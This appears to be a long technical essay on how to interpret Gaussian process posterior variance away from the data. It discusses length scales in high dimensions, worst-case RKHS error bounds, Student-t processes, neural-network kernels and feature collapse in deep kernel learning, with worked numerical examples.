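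Modellers often combine kernels, since the sum and the product of two kernels are also kernels. Adding a linear kernel to a squared-exponential one describes a wiggly curve around a linear trend, and the trend eventually makes v grow as d². Multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one describes a cycle that slowly changes shape. The variance then dips at each whole period away from the data, by less each time, and settles at s².

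The length scale can also vary across the input space, though one cannot simply replace ℓ by a function ℓ(x) in the squared-exponential formula, because the result may not be a valid kernel. Rasmussen and Williams give a valid version, due to Mark Gibbs, which for one input is

k(x, x') = s² √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x')/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²)) exp(−(x − x')²/(ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²)).

They point out that, as an odd side effect, the covariance drops sharply between a region with a short length scale and one with a long length scale, because of the square-root factor in the kernel. If ℓ(x) jumps from 1 to 10, the correlation across the border is at most 0.45, however close the two inputs are. One measurement on the short side then leaves v at 0.82 or more just across the border, even though a modeller might have expected the smooth region to be easy to predict.

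### One length scale per input

When a function has several inputs, modellers usually give each its own length scale. The kernel becomes s² exp(−½ Σⱼ dⱼ²/ℓⱼ²), where dⱼ is the difference in input j, and for a single measurement

v = s² − s⁴ exp(−Σⱼ dⱼ²/ℓⱼ²)/(s² + σ²).

Suppose there are two inputs, with length scales of 1 and 30. Moving 3 units along the first raises v from 0.09 to 1.00, as before. Moving 3 units along the second raises it only to 0.10, and moving 10 units raises it only to 0.19. A test case that is very unusual only in the second input therefore gets nearly the same error bars as a training point.

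This is deliberate. The technique, usually called automatic relevance determination, fits the length scales in the hope that irrelevant inputs will get very long ones. Lecture slides from the course *Introduction to Machine Learning* describe a very long length scale as effectively removing its input from the inference. If the input really is irrelevant, unfamiliar values of it should not increase the model's uncertainty.

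A long length scale doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant, however. Piironen and Vehtari warn in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that the function may instead be linear in that input. The slope of f along input j has prior variance s²/ℓⱼ², so a long ℓⱼ combined with a large s² still allows a steep straight line. Such a model will extend the line far beyond the data with small error bars, even though the data don't show whether the function bends there.

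Fitting by marginal likelihood can also fail to determine the length scales. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show that the marginal likelihood depends on the length scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of training inputs. With n training inputs, there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. If the function has more input dimensions than there are pairs, some changes to the length scales leave every distance, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged.

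Two measurements of a function of two inputs, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), show the consequence. The weighted squared distance between them is 1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂², which equals 2 both when the length scales are 1 and 1 and when they are 0.71 and 10. The likelihood is therefore the same for both pairs of length scales, whatever values we measured. But at the point (0, −3), with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1 again, v is 1.00 under the first pair and 0.17 under the second.

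A simpler case of this occurs when an input never varies in training. If every measurement was made at the same temperature, temperature adds nothing to the distance between any two training points, so every length scale for it fits the data equally well. Whether v rises when the temperature first changes then depends only on the modeller's prior for that length scale.

### Why many inputs call for longer length scales

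Distances grow with the number of inputs, D. For two points drawn at random from a cube with sides of length 1, the squared difference in each input averages 1/6, so the squared distance averages D/6 and a typical distance is √(D/6). Distances also cluster around this typical value. With 100 inputs, almost every pair of random points is about 4.1 apart, give or take 0.24, so a new point has no near neighbours and is about equally far from all the other points.

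A length scale that works well for two inputs is then far too short for many. At ℓ = 0.5, the squared-exponential correlation between two points at the typical distance is 0.51 with two inputs, 0.14 with six and 0.0003 with 24. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured the effect by spreading points evenly through the cube and calculating how much a GP with this length scale could learn from them. With 18 inputs, the model needed about 3,000 points to differ visibly from one in which all function values are independent, and with 24 inputs, 5,000 points were not enough. In such a model, v is close to s² almost everywhere, even deep inside the region the data cover, so it no longer separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

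Their remedy is to let the length scale grow with √D. If ℓ = c√D, the correlation at the typical distance is

exp(−(D/6)/(2c²D)) = exp(−1/(12c²)),

in which D has cancelled. A faster rate would go too far. As Doumont and colleagues note, all scaled distances would then shrink to zero as D grows, and the prior would contain only constant functions.

Hvarfner and colleagues build the scaling into a prior for the length scale, in which log ℓ is Gaussian with mean √2 + ½ log D and standard deviation √3. The density of ℓ peaks at about 0.2√D, which is 0.5 for six inputs and 6.5 for a thousand. They also rescale the outputs to have variance 1 and fix s² at 1. On five standard problems with between 124 and 6,392 inputs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation with this prior was best by a clear margin on two and among the top two methods on the others. Until then, many researchers had thought the ordinary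 method would fail beyond about 20 inputs. BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, now includes the same prior.

The prior is very wide, and its width matters for v. Its median is 4.1√D, twenty times its peak. Suppose we take 100 random measurements of a function of 1,000 inputs, with σ² = 0.1, and treat all distances as equal, which is nearly true. If every pair of points has correlation ρ, the formula for the posterior variance reduces to

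v = 1 − nρ²/(1 + σ² + (n − 1)ρ).

With the length scale at the peak of its prior, ρ is 0.14 and v at a new random point is 0.87. With the length scale at the prior median, ρ is 0.995 and v is 0.006. Both length scales are reasonable under the prior, but the function is almost unknown with the first and almost fully determined with the second.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace the older failures partly to a numerical problem. Software usually fits ℓ by starting from some value and following the slope of the marginal likelihood uphill. If the starting value is too short, all correlations are practically zero and stay that way when ℓ changes slightly, so the slope vanishes. They drew a function of 1,000 variables from a GP with ℓ = 0.5, gave the fitting routine ten measurements and started it at 0.69, a common default. After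 500 steps, ℓ had not changed. When they started at √D/10 instead, plain maximum likelihood was competitive with the best methods, without any prior that favours long length scales. They acknowledge that this does not help if the function varies over short distances, because a GP then needs a short length scale and cannot model the function globally.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether separate length scales are worth fitting when D is large. They drew functions whose true length scales differed between inputs, fitted each function with separate length scales and with a single shared one, and scored the predictive distributions on held-out points, penalising error bars that were too narrow or too wide. The shared length scale did better at every number of inputs and every training size they reported, even though it was wrong by construction. In their optimisation tests with 100 inputs,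 separate length scales did better only when the true ones differed enormously, by up to 199 to 1. A shared length scale also prevents any input from dropping out of the distance, so v responds equally to novelty in every input.

Most of the other evidence for long length scales comes from optimisation, and it is limited evidence about v. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results with around 1,000 inputs to searching close to the best point found so far, rather than to a well-fitted model. They add that two popular test problems have a simple structure that rewards long length scales. Doumont and colleagues matched the best results with a linear kernel after mapping the inputs onto a sphere to stop the rush to the boundary. The same linear model generally predicted worse than a squared-exponential one at randomly chosen test points. A length scale can therefore work well for optimisation,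 near points already tried, and still give the wrong variance at a random input far from all of them.

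## The case for reading the posterior variance as a worst-case error bound

An engineer who must guarantee that a machine stays within its limits is usually working with one machine, whose dynamics are fixed. An error averaged over functions drawn from a prior does not bound the model's error for that machine. Control theorists and numerical analysts therefore use v(x) to bound the error for a fixed function. They assume only that the function's RKHS norm is at most some number B, and need no prior over functions. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, compute with a Gaussian process but call its prior and noise model "only an aid to algorithm design".

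### The norm of a function

For a weighted sum of kernel functions, f = Σᵢ cᵢk(·, zᵢ), the RKHS norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ).

A single bump of height h has norm h/s, so with s² = 1 a bump of height 3 has norm 3. Rapid change adds more to the norm than height does. With ℓ = 1, a function that equals 1 at both 0 and 1 can have a norm as low as 1.12, but one that falls from 1 to −1 over that distance has a norm of at least 2.25. If the same fall happens over a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 20. A longer length scale raises the minimum norm for the same change. With ℓ = 3, a function that falls from 1 to −1 between 0 and 1 has a norm of at least 6.1.

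### The bound without noise

The derivation starts from the reproducing property, which gives the RKHS its name. The value of f at x equals an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, where ⟨f, f⟩ = ‖f‖². If the measurements have no noise, the posterior mean is m(x) = Σᵢ aᵢf(xᵢ) with a = K⁻¹kₓ. Writing every function value as an inner product gives

f(x) − m(x) = ⟨f, r⟩, where r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ).

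The function r is what remains of k(·, x) after the kernel functions at the training inputs have reproduced as much of it as they can. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so the error is at most ‖f‖‖r‖. Multiplying out ‖r‖² gives

‖r‖² = k(x, x) − 2aᵀkₓ + aᵀKa,

which is v(x) computed with σ² = 0. Hence

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B√v(x).

Without noise, the posterior variance v(x) is the mean squared error over functions drawn from the prior, which is the Bayesian interpretation, and also the square of the largest error over all functions with norm at most 1.

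With one exact measurement at 0 and s² = ℓ = 1, v(2) is 0.982, so the error at 2 is at most 0.99B. A multiple of r reaches this limit, since it is zero at 0 and 0.99B at 2. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) proves that no other method can guarantee a smaller error. The functions r/‖r‖ and −r/‖r‖ are both zero at every training input, so any method gets the same data from both and must make the same prediction. But their values at x are √v(x) and −√v(x), so the prediction is wrong by at least √v(x) for one of them.

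The measured values can tighten the bound, although they do not affect v. Fitting them uses up part of the allowed norm, and Cho shows that √(B² − ‖m‖²) can replace B. If B = 1 and the measurement at 0 is 0.8, the largest possible error at 2 drops from 0.99 to 0.59.

The signal variance s² has no effect on the noiseless bound, because quadrupling it doubles √v but halves the norm of every function. B sets the scale of the error bars instead, so someone who reports the usual Bayesian interval of ±1.96√v has in effect chosen B = 1.96.

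The two readings nevertheless apply to different functions. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out that a function drawn from a GP almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, because it is rougher than any function in the RKHS. Anyone who believes the prior should therefore expect any finite norm bound B to be too small.

### Adding noise

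With noisy measurements, the error has two parts, which correspond to the two parts of v(x) in Faulwasser and Molodchyk's decomposition. The first is the error that the weights a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ would give on noise-free measurements, which is at most B times the square root of their bracketed term. The second comes from the noise and has variance σ²aᵀa. For a single input and Gaussian noise, adding 1.96σ√(aᵀa) to the bound on the first part gives a bound on the total error that holds with 95% probability.

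Engineers usually need more than this. They want a guarantee for every input at once, even when they have used earlier results to choose later measurements, as methods for safe exploration do. The standard form is

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β√v(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The function f is fixed, so the probability refers only to the noise. The multiplier β increases with B, the noise level and the information the measurements provide about f, and also as the permitted failure probability δ decreases.

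Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind, for noise that never exceeds σ in size. In the notation used here,

β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where t is one more than the number of measurements. The maximum information gain γ is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ²) that t inputs could produce, wherever one placed them. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the multiplier to

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

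for noise with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, and a GP whose noise variance is set slightly above 1. The improvement is very large. With B = 2, a noise level of 1, 50 measurements, δ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the earlier formula gives a β of about 600 and the later one gives 6.1.

Both formulas allow for the most informative inputs anyone could have chosen. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, instead compute β from the inputs actually measured, since a controller needs the bound only after the data have arrived. Control researchers still use this approach. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), for example, derives such a bound for a faster, approximate GP and adds a term for the approximation error.

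The theorem that Fiedler and colleagues print needs a correction when the noise variance λ given to the GP is below 1. Their formula is β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. Take a single measurement with R = 1, B = 1, δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The GP nearly reproduces the measurement, so its error there is about as large as the noise, typically around 1. But the formula gives a bound of only 0.033. Rescaling the kernel so that the noise variance becomes 1 avoids the problem. If the GP uses the true noise variance, the result is

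β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The table shows several bounds for the example of one measurement at 0, with s² = ℓ = 1, σ² = 0.1, B = 1 and a probability of 95%. Fiedler and colleagues give a second bound, for inputs fixed in advance, that adds a separate noise term to B√v(x).

| Half-width of the interval | At 0 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian interval, 1.96√v | 0.59 | 1.94 |
| Worst case, one input | 0.65 | 1.07 |
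| Worst case, all inputs, measurements fixed in advance | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Worst case, all inputs, measurements chosen as one goes (β√v) | 1.17 | 3.86 |

A worst-case interval can be narrower than a Bayesian one. When s² = 1, a function with norm 1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, which is a stronger assumption about f(2) than the prior makes. With B = 3, the one-input bound at 2 would be 3.05.

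The last row shows a weakness of bounds that have the form β√v. At the input 2, almost none of v comes from noise, but β still includes an allowance for noise that multiplies all of √v. The resulting bound of 3.86 is useless, because the assumption B = 1 already implies that f(2) lies between −1 and 1.

### Extrapolating a time series

Cho applies the worst-case reading to interrupted time series, which researchers use to estimate the effect of an event that affects everyone at once. There is no unaffected group for comparison, so they have to extrapolate from the period before the event. Cho defines extrapolation uncertainty as the most that two functions can differ at a later date x if both have norm at most B and agree at every earlier input. The difference between two such functions has norm at most 2B and is zero at all the training inputs. By the same argument as before, they differ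 at x by at most 2B√v(x), with v computed without noise, and some pair of functions attains this bound.

The example is *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban. The data are monthly background checks, a proxy for handgun purchases. Over the 72 months before the ruling, a straight trend scaled to variance 1 requires a norm bound of B = 3.52 under a squared-exponential kernel. Adding a periodic and a linear kernel reduces this to B = 0.96. With s² = 1, a function that climbs by h has a squared-exponential norm of at least h/√2, so the norm required for a trend with a fixed slope grows with the length of the series, whereas under the linear kernel it depends only on the slope.

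The reported band assumes B = 1. The trend satisfies this assumption under the combined kernel, but with the squared-exponential kernel alone the band would be too narrow by a factor of up to 3.52. The combined kernel's smaller B does not by itself make its bound tighter, because with a linear kernel v keeps growing with distance.

In simulations with 12 to 120 months of data before the event, Cho's 95% intervals covered the truth at least 95% of the time. That is encouraging for smooth trends with yearly cycles, like those simulated. For the ruling, the estimate is 15.1 extra checks per 100,000 D.C. residents over four months, with an interval from 13.0 to 17.3. This extrapolation was fairly easy because the ban had kept the earlier series near zero.

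### Choosing B

The obvious objection is that modellers rarely know B. Data can show that a proposed B is too small but never that it is large enough. For example, when s² = 1, an exact measurement of 0.8 at 0 rules out any B below 0.8. But adding a multiple of r to the function leaves every measurement unchanged and can make the norm arbitrarily large. An upper estimate of B therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves between and beyond the measurements. Cho accepts this, calling the norm "a quantity the data cannot estimate".

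The choice matters most away from the data. In the sine-curve example, the posterior mean at 9 is 0 and v is 1, so even the noiseless bound only places f(9) between −B and B, which we had already assumed before taking any measurements.

For that example, no finite B is correct. Functions in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel decay to zero at large distances, and they are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Because sin(x) + ½ sin(4x) doesn't decay, it isn't in the RKHS, even if we restrict the inputs to between 0 and 9. Functions in the RKHS can approximate it as closely as we like on that interval, but their norms grow without limit as the fit improves. A valid bound would need another term for the approximation error.

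A wrong length scale can cause the same failure. The bump exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under a kernel with ℓ = 1, 1.23 with ℓ = 0.5, and 1.89 with ℓ = 1.4. Its norm is infinite for ℓ ≥ √2, so a modeller who overestimates the length scale by half, using ℓ = 1.5, would have no valid B to choose.

Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They generated 50 functions and gave the GP 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With the correct kernel, β was between 4.2 and 5.0, and the bound held every time. They then gave the GP a length scale of 0.5 for functions generated with 0.2. The bound failed more often than δ permits for two of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. These failures appeared only when they built the test functions from a particular set of basis functions, and not when they used random sums of kernel functions, which is the usual method. A bound may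 therefore hold in a simulation only because of how the test functions were generated.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is to choose a length scale that is surely too short, since every function in the RKHS of a longer length scale is also in that of a shorter one. The bound then holds only if B is increased, although Fiedler and colleagues conclude that it holds without change. B must increase because, with D inputs, the function's norm can grow by a factor of up to (true ℓ/assumed ℓ)^(D/2). Halving the length scale can multiply the norm by 1.4 with one input and by 32 with ten. The shorter length scale also makes v rise sooner.

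They also derive a bound that allows for a limited difference between the true kernel and the assumed one. In the test with the wrong length scale, this bound held every time, but its intervals averaged about 95 wide for data with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

For optimisation, Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing B and doubling the guess when necessary. A few bad early choices do little harm to an average over many trials, but even one may be unacceptable if the bound is meant to prevent a crash. Control engineers often set β to a constant. Fiedler and colleagues object that this may work in practice but gives up the guarantee that was the reason for using the bound.

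Other researchers avoid the need for B by bringing back a prior. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) assumes that the function is a draw from a GP. It bounds the error on a finite grid of inputs and uses a limit on the function's slope to cover the points in between.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, extend this approach to unknown length scales. They start with a prior over the length scales, update it with the data and find a range that contains the true values with high probability. The bound uses v computed with the shortest length scales in the range, multiplied by a factor large enough to cover all the others. To get part of that factor, they take the square root of the ratio of longest to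 shortest length scale for each input and multiply the results together. If each of 21 length scales is uncertain by a factor of three, this product is about 100,000.

Such a bound is far too wide to use, so in their experiments Capone and colleagues kept the shortest length scales but set the multiplier by hand, to about 1.4 standard deviations. On robot-arm data with 21 inputs and 10,000 training points, 1% of test points fell outside the resulting interval, compared with 97% for an ordinary GP with the same multiplier. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, the figures were 35% and 48%. Their formula compares noisy test values with an interval meant for the function itself, so noise may account for some of these misses. The results support using shorter length scales when the data leave the length scales uncertain, but they do not test the theorem, which requires the full multiplier.

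Capone and colleagues find no direct equivalent of their method for a fixed function with a bounded norm, because that setting has no probability distribution for narrowing down the length scales. They consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian view.

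## The case that uncertainty away from data reflects the kernel

The Bayesian interpretation of v(x) requires the right prior, and the worst-case interpretation requires a bound on the RKHS norm. Both take the kernel as given. Sceptics hold that far from the data, v(x) depends almost entirely on the kernel. In the sine-curve example, the variance at x = 9 is 1 because the signal variance was set to 1 before the fit.

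### Surprising measurements

With fixed hyperparameters, v(x) does not depend on the observed outputs. In the earlier model with one measurement at 0 and s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the measurement has a prior standard deviation of 1.05. If the result is 10, more than nine standard deviations from the prior mean, the prediction at 2 becomes 1.23. Such a result would make most people start to doubt the kernel, but v(2) stays at 0.983.

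Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, identify two significant drawbacks of GPs in aerospace design, where performance can vary smoothly and then change abruptly, as when a wing stalls. One is that, for fixed hyperparameters, the posterior variance depends only on where the data were observed, not on the observed values. They prefer to replace the Gaussian prior with a Student's-T process rather than rely on re-estimating the hyperparameters.

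Their replacement, the Student-t process, is a distribution over functions with heavier tails than a GP. A parameter ν, which must exceed 2, sets how heavy they are, and the process approaches a GP as ν grows. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that with the same kernel and hyperparameters the posterior mean is the same as a GP's, while every posterior variance is multiplied by

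(ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2), where β = yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The quantity β measures how far the observations depart from the prior, and it averages n if the prior is right. With ν = 5, a result of 10 gives a factor of 23.5 and raises v(2) to 23.1, while a result of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.81 and lowers v(2) to 0.79.

This answers only part of the complaint, because the factor is a single number for the whole input space and so changes the height of v but not its shape. Shah and colleagues prove that the same process arises from a GP whose overall scale is unknown. A surprising measurement can therefore be evidence that the function's values are larger than expected, but never that the length scale is too long. The factor also multiplies the noise variance, because they include the noise in the kernel to keep the formulas exact. In the example, 91% of the predictive variance at 2 is therefore epistemic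 whether the result was 0.5 or 10.

In their regression tests, the Student-t process gave the held-out data a higher likelihood than a GP on all five data sets, which included Swiss rainfall and wine quality. Its squared error was lower on three and slightly higher on two. They had drawn one of the five data sets from a GP. On such data, no model can beat a GP with the right hyperparameters on average, so the likelihood gain there probably reflects errors in the fitted hyperparameters.

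### A prior with two functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayesian neural networks are not automatically uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values.

They begin with a thought experiment. Suppose the prior contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g on a bounded range. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty about the function remains, inside or outside that range.

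If g and h differ by 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.1, each measurement typically multiplies the odds in favour of g by about 150. Starting from even odds, three measurements reduce the epistemic variance from 0.25 to less than a millionth, even at inputs a thousand units away. Every step follows Bayes' rule, and the certainty arises because the prior contains no third function that agrees with g near the data and differs from it elsewhere. A squared-exponential kernel makes v high far from data because its prior contains many such functions.

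### A constant minus a density

For this kernel, v(x) has a simple approximate form. When the training inputs lie several length scales apart, the Gram matrix K is nearly s² times the identity, and

v(x) ≈ s² − (s⁴/(s² + σ²)) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/ℓ²),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to training input i. The sum puts a bump on each training input and adds the bumps up. Statisticians use the same construction, called a kernel density estimate, to estimate a distribution from samples. The posterior variance is then a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of x, and so it is high for any input unlike those in training.

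D'Angelo and Henning offer this as a loose description, and it is less accurate when the inputs are close together. They write the reduction in variance as a weighted sum of kernel values. The weights can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they cannot. With measurements at −1 and 0, the weight on the measurement at −1 in the prediction at 1 is −0.26. The variance also responds to density much less than a density estimate does. Taking ten measurements at 0 instead of one multiplies the sum of bumps by ten but raises the reduction in v(0) only from 0.909 to 0.990. So v hardly separates common inputs from rare ones, though it can separate covered regions from uncovered ones.

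D'Angelo and Henning use the word "epistemic" for the variance in a region where the data source never produces points, but they doubt it is the right word, because more data from that source would not remove the variance.

### Neural networks as Gaussian processes

A neural network with random weights also defines a distribution over functions. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that, for a network with one hidden layer, this distribution approaches a GP as the layer's width goes to infinity. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. An architecture therefore has its own kernel, so D'Angelo and Henning could use exact GP formulas to study Bayesian inference in infinitely wide networks.

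Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer, D inputs, and variances σ_w² and σ_b² for the weights and biases, let

q(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² xᵀx'/D.

The kernel is

k(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(q(x, x) q(x', x')) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where cos θ = q(x, x')/√(q(x, x) q(x', x')).

The density argument fails for this kernel for two reasons. The prior variance k(x, x) grows with the square of the distance from the origin instead of staying constant. The covariance between two inputs depends on their sizes and the angle between them, and it need not fall as the inputs move apart.

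Suppose a model with a ReLU prior has one input, both weight variances set to 1 and σ² set to 0.1, and the function is measured at 2 and 4. The posterior variance is 0.077 at 2 and 0.092 at 4, but only 0.050 at 3, where there is no measurement. A squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 gives 0.40 at 3. Functions from the ReLU prior are made of straight pieces, with most of the bends near zero, so they are almost straight between 2 and 4. The estimate at 3 is therefore close to the average of the two noisy measurements, which is more precise than either. The low variance is justified only if the true function is also nearly straight there, and two measurements are not enough to determine that.

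Other types of unit give different kernels. A layer of cosine units gives nearly a squared-exponential kernel with length scale √D/σ_w, so a choice about the weights also sets the length scale. A layer of Gaussian bumps behaves similarly near the origin, but its prior variance shrinks further out, where few bumps are centred, so the network's predictive uncertainty falls again far from all data.

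Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the comparison with finite networks on 20 points from two clusters in a plane. Exact inference is not possible for these networks, so they drew weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but comparatively accurate. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the infinite networks. In another test, with data in two concentric rings, the squared-exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in the central hole and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU networks did not. Changing the prior on the weights but not the architecture also changed the uncertainty greatly, although both versions fitted the data well.

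These are small problems in one or two dimensions, chosen so that the answer is visible. They still rule out infinite width and crude approximate inference as explanations.

### Digit images

D'Angelo and Henning also trained each GP to separate one pair of handwritten digits, such as 0 from 1, using 1,000 images labeled −1 or 1. They tested whether v was higher for unfamiliar images, which were the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher v than a random test image of the familiar digits. Guessing scores 0.5. For the cosine networks, the table gives the length scale from the formula above.

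| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network, ℓ ≈ 2.8 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network, ℓ ≈ 28 | 98.9% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

No density argument supports the ReLU kernel, yet it had the best score on clothing in this table. The kernels are hard to tell apart on the other digits because scores varied by about 0.06 between digit pairs. Longer length scales also did better on clothing, although the density argument becomes exact only as the length scale shrinks to zero.

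D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to the number of dimensions, since 1,000 examples are far too few to cover the space of 784-pixel images. A short length scale gives high variance to even some test images of familiar digits, while a long one gives low variance to some unfamiliar images. No intermediate value avoids both errors, because some unfamiliar images are closer to the training set, pixel by pixel, than some test images of familiar digits.

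The ReLU network scored high even though it was also confident about some images unlike digits. When D'Angelo and Henning mapped v over flat slices through the space of images, the points where v was lowest barely looked like digits. A benchmark covers only the unfamiliar images someone thought to include. D'Angelo and Henning suggest working in the opposite direction, by drawing inputs from the regions where v is low and checking whether they resemble the training data.

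### Is a confident periodic model wrong?

D'Angelo and Henning's last argument is that good prediction and high uncertainty far from the data can conflict. They took 35 noisy samples of sin(x) between 0 and 12.5, about two periods, and fitted one GP with a squared-exponential kernel and another with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood. But its variance stayed low along the whole line, so the variance could not be used to detect that an input of 1,000 lies far outside the data.

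They call this a trade-off. Prior knowledge improves prediction by excluding functions, but uncertainty far from data is high only if many functions remain that the data have not excluded.

The example is weaker evidence that v is wrong. The true function is periodic, so if the period is known, the prediction at 1,000 is about as accurate as the one at 5, and a low variance is correct. The periodic model fails at recognising inputs unlike those in training, which is a different task. An input can be unfamiliar and still easy to predict, so a perfect measure of uncertainty about the function would sometimes be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs.

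The model's confidence still needs support from outside the data. An oceanographer has astronomical reasons to expect tides to repeat, but an engineer who chose a periodic kernel because it fitted two cycles of a vibrating machine has no comparable reason, and both would get the same v. Small errors in the period also matter, because v is calculated as if the period were known. If the fitted period of sin(x) is 0.1% too long, the prediction at x = 1,000 is out of step by about a sixth of a cycle and can be wrong by almost 1, but v does not increase.

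### Kernels on learned features

The digit test suggests a reply to the sceptics. If pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images are, the data could help to choose a better one. Deep kernel learning, which Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this by training a neural network h to turn each input into a list of features and applying an ordinary kernel to those features, as k(h(x), h(x')). Training adjusts the network and the kernel together to raise the marginal likelihood or an approximation to it. The value of v away from the data then depends on both what the network learned and the formula chosen in advance.

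In practice, learned kernels often made uncertainty estimates worse because of feature collapse, where the network maps distinct inputs to the same features. If h(x) equals h(xᵢ) for some training input xᵢ, then v(x) equals v(xᵢ), however different the two inputs are. Long length scales have a milder form of this effect when they remove an irrelevant input variable from the kernel. A network can remove any combination of input variables that isn't needed to fit the training labels, including one that would have revealed an unfamiliar case.

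Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace the fault to the training objective. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I).

By the end of training, the first term settles near −n/2. Further gains must come from shrinking the determinant, which the network can do by moving the features closer together. For two inputs with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 when their features are far apart and 0.21 when they coincide, which raises the second term by 0.88. The objective contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so it doesn't prevent the network from mapping those to the same features too.

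### Keeping distinct inputs apart

The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require constants L₁ and L₂, both positive, with

L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. For v, the condition means that a kernel with length scale ℓ on the features behaves, for any pair of inputs, like one with a length scale between ℓ/L₂ and ℓ/L₁ on the inputs. Collapse corresponds to L₁ = 0 and an infinite length scale.

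Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), tries to enforce the condition with residual layers and spectral normalisation. A residual layer outputs its input x plus a correction g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weight matrices during training so that none stretches a vector by more than a set factor. If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α, with α below 1, the whole layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

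These limits multiply from layer to layer. With 12 layers and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 0.28 of their original size or grow to 3.1 times it. In the one-measurement example with ℓ = 1, v at a distance of 3 then lies between 0.56 and 1.00. With α = 0.5, distances can shrink to 0.0002 of their original size, and v could be as low as 0.09, its value at the measurement. The constraint is useful only when α is small, which also limits what the network can learn.

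Liu and colleagues justify the method with a worst-case argument. Outside the region the data cover, the true labels could be anything. For several standard scoring rules, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss follows the model inside that region and gives every class equal probability outside it. Making this prediction therefore requires measuring how far an input is from the training data. But the argument assumes that the chosen distance is meaningful, which is what the sceptics question.

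To handle large data sets, SNGP also replaces the GP with a linear model that has a finite number of random features. As with the linear kernel, data in one region then reduce the variance everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on 1,000 points and on a million from the same distribution. In regions with no data, the error bars were wide with 1,000 points but nearly vanished with a million.

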